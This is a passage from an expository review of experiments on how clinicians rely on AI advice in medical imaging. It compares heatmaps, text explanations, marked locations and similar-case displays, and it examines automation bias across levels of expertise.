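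Average reliance was 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the final estimate depended on the expert's first estimate (coefficient 0.55) and the AI's prediction (0.44). They conclude that the AI carried almost as much weight as the expert's own judgement. But the AI's prediction would help predict the final estimate even if the expert had ignored it, because the prediction and the final estimate both partly reflect the true percentage. The AI's influence was weaker but still present when its advice was poor, which is better evidence that it swayed the experts.

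Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, with 19 in each condition. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but this could be chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely. Average reliance showed a statistically significant rise, from 0.48 to 0.54. Hurried experts may have relied more on the AI, but their own estimates were also less accurate. If those estimates also became less consistent, measured reliance could have risen for that reason alone.

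Casu, the chief medical officer of a company that sells AI software for pathology, recommends attention maps and overlays because they make the AI's reasoning "visible and, therefore, contestable". Rosbach's experts still replaced 38 correct answers with wrong ones, even though they could see example images and marked cells. An attention map might be even harder to contest because it doesn't show whether a red area counted for or against the diagnosis. Casu also suggests that pathologists record their own assessment before they see the AI's. This would at least show which answers they changed after seeing it, without a two-week gap between the two assessments.

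### Marks that leave the tissue visible

Pathologists rely on colour to interpret a slide. The standard stain turns cell nuclei blue or purple and most of the surrounding material pink. A semi-transparent heatmap changes these colours, and a strong one can hide the shape of the nuclei, which the pathologist needs to see to decide whether the cells are cancerous. The problem is worst in the areas the map highlights most strongly.

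A plain circle that appears only on request would avoid this, and pathologists could search the slide themselves before asking for it. A circle is also simpler than a heatmap because it means only that something there deserves a look. But the software needs a cut-off for what to circle, so a weakly suspicious area below it would look the same as one that the AI had cleared.

A circle works best if the AI has learned to locate lesions. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* (Requa, Godard and colleagues, 2022) describes a system trained partly on 2,188 skin slides with hand-drawn outlines. Its overlay shows pathologists the regions relevant to the diagnosis. A circle around the hottest part of an attention heatmap would leave the tissue visible but might contain no tumour.

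Circles also disappear from view when the pathologist zooms in somewhere else. NaviPath's markers at the edge of the screen solve this by pointing to places outside the current view. They cover little of the tissue, but they make it easy to jump from one recommendation to the next without seeing the tissue in between. Researchers could test this by placing small metastases between the recommended regions and comparing how often pathologists find them with and without the markers.

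## Experiments on heatmaps and reliance without eye tracking

Like most experiments on AI advice, Rosbach's recorded pathologists' answers but not where they looked. These experiments run online or at an ordinary workstation, so researchers can recruit dozens or even hundreds of clinicians and randomly assign who sees an explanation. Some also showed real saliency heatmaps on medical images, unlike the two gaze experiments on right and wrong advice. Experiments without eye tracking can measure whether a heatmap changes how often clinicians accept right and wrong advice, but not whether the clinicians inspected the image.

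### Heatmaps of deliberately biased models

In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians reject the advice of a model that relies on the wrong evidence. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's chest radiograph, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI rated the same three diagnoses, and its explanations were heatmaps laid over the radiographs. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also received these explanations and 231 did not.

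Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, and others were deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age, then presented its output as pneumonia predictions. Its heatmap highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because low bone density is a sign of age. Another model linked excess weight with heart failure, and its heatmap highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

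These maps correctly showed evidence that was plainly irrelevant, since nobody diagnoses pneumonia from a collar bone. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and these were their results with it:

| | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of those points. Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved in the study, noted in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. With the standard models, the heatmaps raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which is almost the same gain. If they had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased models.

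Many of the clinicians may not have known what to look for. Two thirds were unaware that an AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A clinician could also have noticed the coloured bones and reasonably taken them for an ordinary imprecise map, since Saporta and colleagues found that even an accurate classifier's heatmap often had its hottest point in the wrong place. Or the clinicians may have barely looked at the radiograph, because they also had the patient's symptoms and other findings to consider. None of them took part as radiologists, so the result may not hold for people who read radiographs all day.

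### Judging the patient and judging the model

Müller's review, which divided the 68 studies by type of task, suggests another reason. In AI-focused tasks, people judged the model, for example by predicting its answer or detecting a bias. In image-focused tasks, they judged the image with the model's help, as clinicians do. Heatmaps helped more often in AI-focused tasks, and usually only when the AI was wrong. When they helped in image-focused tasks, the AI was usually right.

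Jabbour's clinicians had an image-focused task, diagnosing a patient. But the heatmap could protect them from biased advice only if they also did an AI-focused task that nobody had set them, working out what the model relied on. Researchers could test this explanation by asking half the clinicians to name the model's evidence before giving a diagnosis. If that group rejected the biased advice more often, the heatmap had contained the necessary information and the clinicians had not used it.

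The review covers photographs of everyday objects as well as medical images, and Müller found only limited evidence on how expertise changes the effects. It is therefore stronger evidence for the general distinction than for any prediction about radiologists. Müller also found that the method used to make the map mattered surprisingly little, while the choice of comparison mattered a great deal.

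*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a saliency map. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image. Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and the map. Adding the map to the prediction therefore raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. A manufacturer that compared the map display only with no AI would credit the heatmap with a 6-point gain, most of which came with the prediction alone.

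The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' two studies gained 0.9 and 2.8 points from explanations, and Jabbour's clinicians gained 1.5 from the heatmaps of standard models. The displays and tasks differed, so these numbers don't measure the same effect. But when the AI is mostly right, most of the benefit seems to come from its answer, and explanations seem to add little.

### Text, heatmaps and both together

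*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students trained in reading chest radiographs, most of them not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 radiographs. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present.

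The participants saw 20 images in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with text, or with both. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions, which protects the comparison from the practice effects that weaken several of the gaze studies. The Grad-CAM heatmaps came from a grid of 7 × 7 cells, even coarser than is usual for chest radiographs. The text came from a model trained on real radiology reports and described details such as the location, size and severity of the evidence.

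The AI was right for 70% of the images. Three radiologists also rated how much correct information each explanation contained, which is a separate matter from whether the advice was right. Suppose the AI suggests fluid in the lungs and adds that there is a shadow at the base of the left lung. If the shadow is real but comes from pneumonia, the explanation is largely correct and the advice is wrong. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations:

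| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |

Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. Text did the most harm in the "misleading" cases, where it made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than with no explanation.

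The overall average hid this because text made people agree with the AI more often in general, in 67.3% of cases compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, agreeing more with everything raises the score. If agreement rose by 3.5 points for right and wrong advice alike, accuracy would change by

$$0.7 \times 3.5 - 0.3 \times 3.5 = 1.4 \text{ points}$$

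A reader could thus become more accurate overall by becoming less critical. In the experiment, text helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because a poor text explanation put them off the advice less than a poor heatmap did.

Heatmaps showed the opposite pattern, lowering accuracy by 4.9 points when their quality did not match the advice, for example when a poor map accompanied a correct diagnosis. This suggests that participants took the maps' content into account. Text and heatmap together worked best when explanation and advice did match, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. Greater suspicion of the text does not fully explain the heatmap's effect, since general suspicion would also have led participants to reject more correct advice in the "convincing"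 cases.

Clinicians can't choose to see only the explanations that match the advice, so a hospital could not expect the 6.3-point gain in practice. The study also made many comparisons between subsets of the images, and several of the differences only just reached statistical significance. The finding that text encourages agreement is more secure than the exact ranking of the displays.

Participants ranked text explanations first and heatmaps last, even below no explanation, although text led them to accept wrong advice most often. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, when the two were equally accurate by design. A hospital that chose its display based on clinicians' preferences would probably have chosen text.

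Participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per image with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Adding a heatmap to the text therefore increased the average by only 0.3 seconds, about the length of one fixation. If the heatmap made people check the radiograph more carefully, they must have saved time elsewhere, perhaps by reading the text less closely or by searching less of the image for what the text described.

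### Marked locations and similar cases

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, compared an explanation that points to a place with one that doesn't. They had 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, interpret chest radiographs with AI advice. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* describes the two displays. A "local" explanation directed the physician to a specific area of the radiograph, and a "global" one showed similar images from earlier examinations. These were the accuracy figures that AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* gives:

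| | Marked location | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marking the location raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the AI was wrong. On these averages, marking increases overall accuracy as long as the AI is right in more than a quarter of cases. That is a low threshold, so marking looks worthwhile if the only aim is average accuracy.

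But with either display, physicians got only about one case in four right when the advice was wrong. Which explanation they saw mattered far less than whether the AI was right. Comparing the two doesn't show whether either was better than no explanation.

The physicians spent less time on advice that came with a marked location. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior researchers, said in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* that physicians tended to trust the marked diagnosis more quickly whether or not it was right. A mark should make advice easier to check because it shows the physician where to look. But the physicians did not reject more of the wrong advice when it was marked, which suggests they were not using the mark to check it. Prinster and colleagues also report that the type of explanation affected performance and trust even when the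 physicians were not aware of it.

It is unclear whether showing similar cases solves this problem. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) tested explanations that combined named image features with prototypes (typical examples of a class) on six radiology experts. The experts found the explanations helpful because they covered the same features that radiologists use, but the experts also trusted wrong predictions more when the model explained them. Six people are too few to establish the size of this effect, but Kayser's text had an effect in the same direction.

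The effect of annotations also depends on who sees them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* that annotations on radiographs helped physicians who were not experts in the task when the advice was correct. An annotation that helps a non-specialist find a real abnormality might also help convince them of a false one, but testing this requires incorrect annotations.

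### Wrong advice and experience

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong advice with no heatmap or other explanation. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers presented the suggestions as the output of a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

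| Radiologists' experience | Correct category, right suggestion | Correct category, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the two columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably helped. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. The difference between the groups is still informative, since all three did about equally well with right suggestions but only the very experienced group resisted wrong ones nearly half the time.

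Experience made an even bigger difference in a study of false marks on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. A commercial AI product marked suspected aneurysms on the images of the arteries. Ten of the 20 scans had at least one false mark, typically on a harmless loop or widening in a vessel. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session, half the scans came with AI, so practice could not favour either condition.

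Without AI, the three residents, who had a year or less of neuroradiology experience, were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely marked vessels. With the false marks on the screen, they were certain in 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The number of certain readings fell less among the three board-certified general radiologists, from 18 to 14, and stayed at 19 among the three neuroradiologists.

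The same marks also helped the residents most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the fall could be due to chance. All three groups read faster with AI, the residents by about a minute per scan. A resident who accepts most marks will find nearly all the aneurysms that the AI finds but will also order more unnecessary scans, so whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the marks are false.

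In routine use, most of them would be. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm and the AI has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, the share of marked patients who really have one is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.912}{0.02 \times 0.912 + 0.98 \times 0.165} \approx 0.10$$

Kim and colleagues report that 11.3% of marked patients would have an aneurysm, but that figure is the ratio of true alarms to false ones. Either way, about nine in ten marked patients would not have one. Residents who learned this might trust the marks less than they did in the experiment, where the researchers first showed everyone five correct examples.

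The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study gave the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, while Kim's neuroradiologists ignored the false marks. Kim's study had only three neuroradiologists, so this difference could be chance, but the two studies also gave different kinds of advice. A neuroradiologist can check a mark on a vessel by looking at that vessel, and knows what a harmless loop looks like, whereas a category for a whole breast doesn't show the radiologist where to check. Sánchez similarly suggests that AI helps most when it directs attention to a finding that the clinician can easily inspect, but says that this remains a hypothesis. It would also fit the result for missed cancers in the Nottingham study, since readers have no mark to inspect when the AI misses a cancer.

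Warning clinicians about AI errors may not stop those errors from misleading them. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, still reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in resisting confident advice.

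### The reasons residents gave

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked radiology residents why they had changed their answers. Ten residents assessed 223 breasts on mammograms without AI. Four weeks later, they saw their first answers together with the AI's output. The AI marked suspicious regions, without a heatmap, and rated suspicion as low, medium or high, or reported no findings.

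The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings. For each change to a category or to their confidence, they chose one of three reasons:

| Reason | Category changed (216) | Only confidence changed (325) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 79 | 18 |
| Trusted the AI over their own judgement | 70 | 271 |
| Other or unclear | 67 | 36 |

When residents changed a category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as trust in the AI. The guidance hypothesis predicts the first reason, while the second sounds more like substitution. Of the changed categories, 131 moved closer to the judgement of two expert radiologists and 80 moved further away. The experts' ratings were the only standard, so these figures don't measure how many cancers the residents caught or missed.

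Confidence rose far more often than it fell, and residents mostly attributed the change to trust in the AI. Cîrlig and colleagues see a risk of passive reassurance, but the change may be less worrying than it looks, because agreement from a competent second reader is a good reason to be more confident. It becomes a problem if confidence rises as much for wrong answers as for right ones, and the reported averages don't separate the two.

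When the AI reported no findings, the residents lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times. The AI had analysed only the ordinary mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis slices. Some residents may therefore have dropped a suspicion that came from images the AI never processed.

The reasons the residents gave are only as reliable as their insight into their own decisions. After four weeks, a resident who sees a mark on a region and a low category from the first session will naturally conclude that they overlooked something, when they may have looked at the region for two seconds and dismissed it. Prinster's physicians were affected by explanations without knowing it, which is another reason for caution. The residents also did no second reading without AI, so they might have changed some answers anyway.

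### Results that gaze could explain

Some of these results agree with the gaze studies. The intensive-care physicians tracked by Nagendran and colleagues did not look significantly more at explanations when the advice was unsafe, which fits Jabbour's finding that heatmaps did not expose biased models. The match is looser between Kim's residents, who changed their ratings most, and Belde's novices, who changed their scan paths most, because a changed scan path does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

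In other cases, an eye tracker could distinguish between explanations that the answers alone leave open:

| Result | Gaze if readers did not inspect the evidence | Gaze if they inspected it |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps failed to expose biased models | Little time on the coloured bones | Time on the bones and lungs, but the same diagnosis |
| Marked locations led to faster decisions | Less time on the marked area | As much time on the marked area, but less searching elsewhere |
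| False marks made residents suspect aneurysms | A brief look at the marked vessel | A long look, with doubt remaining |
| Residents said they had overlooked a finding | Gaze never reached it in the first session | Gaze reached it, and the resident dismissed it |

The order of fixations would matter more than the total time for both Kayser's combined display and the dermatologists' outlined features. The order could show whether readers use the heatmap to check the text against the tissue or only to confirm one AI output with another.

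However, gaze can't explain every acceptance of wrong advice. Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. An eye tracker might record a long, careful inspection of the vessel before the radiologist requested a scan they thought unnecessary.
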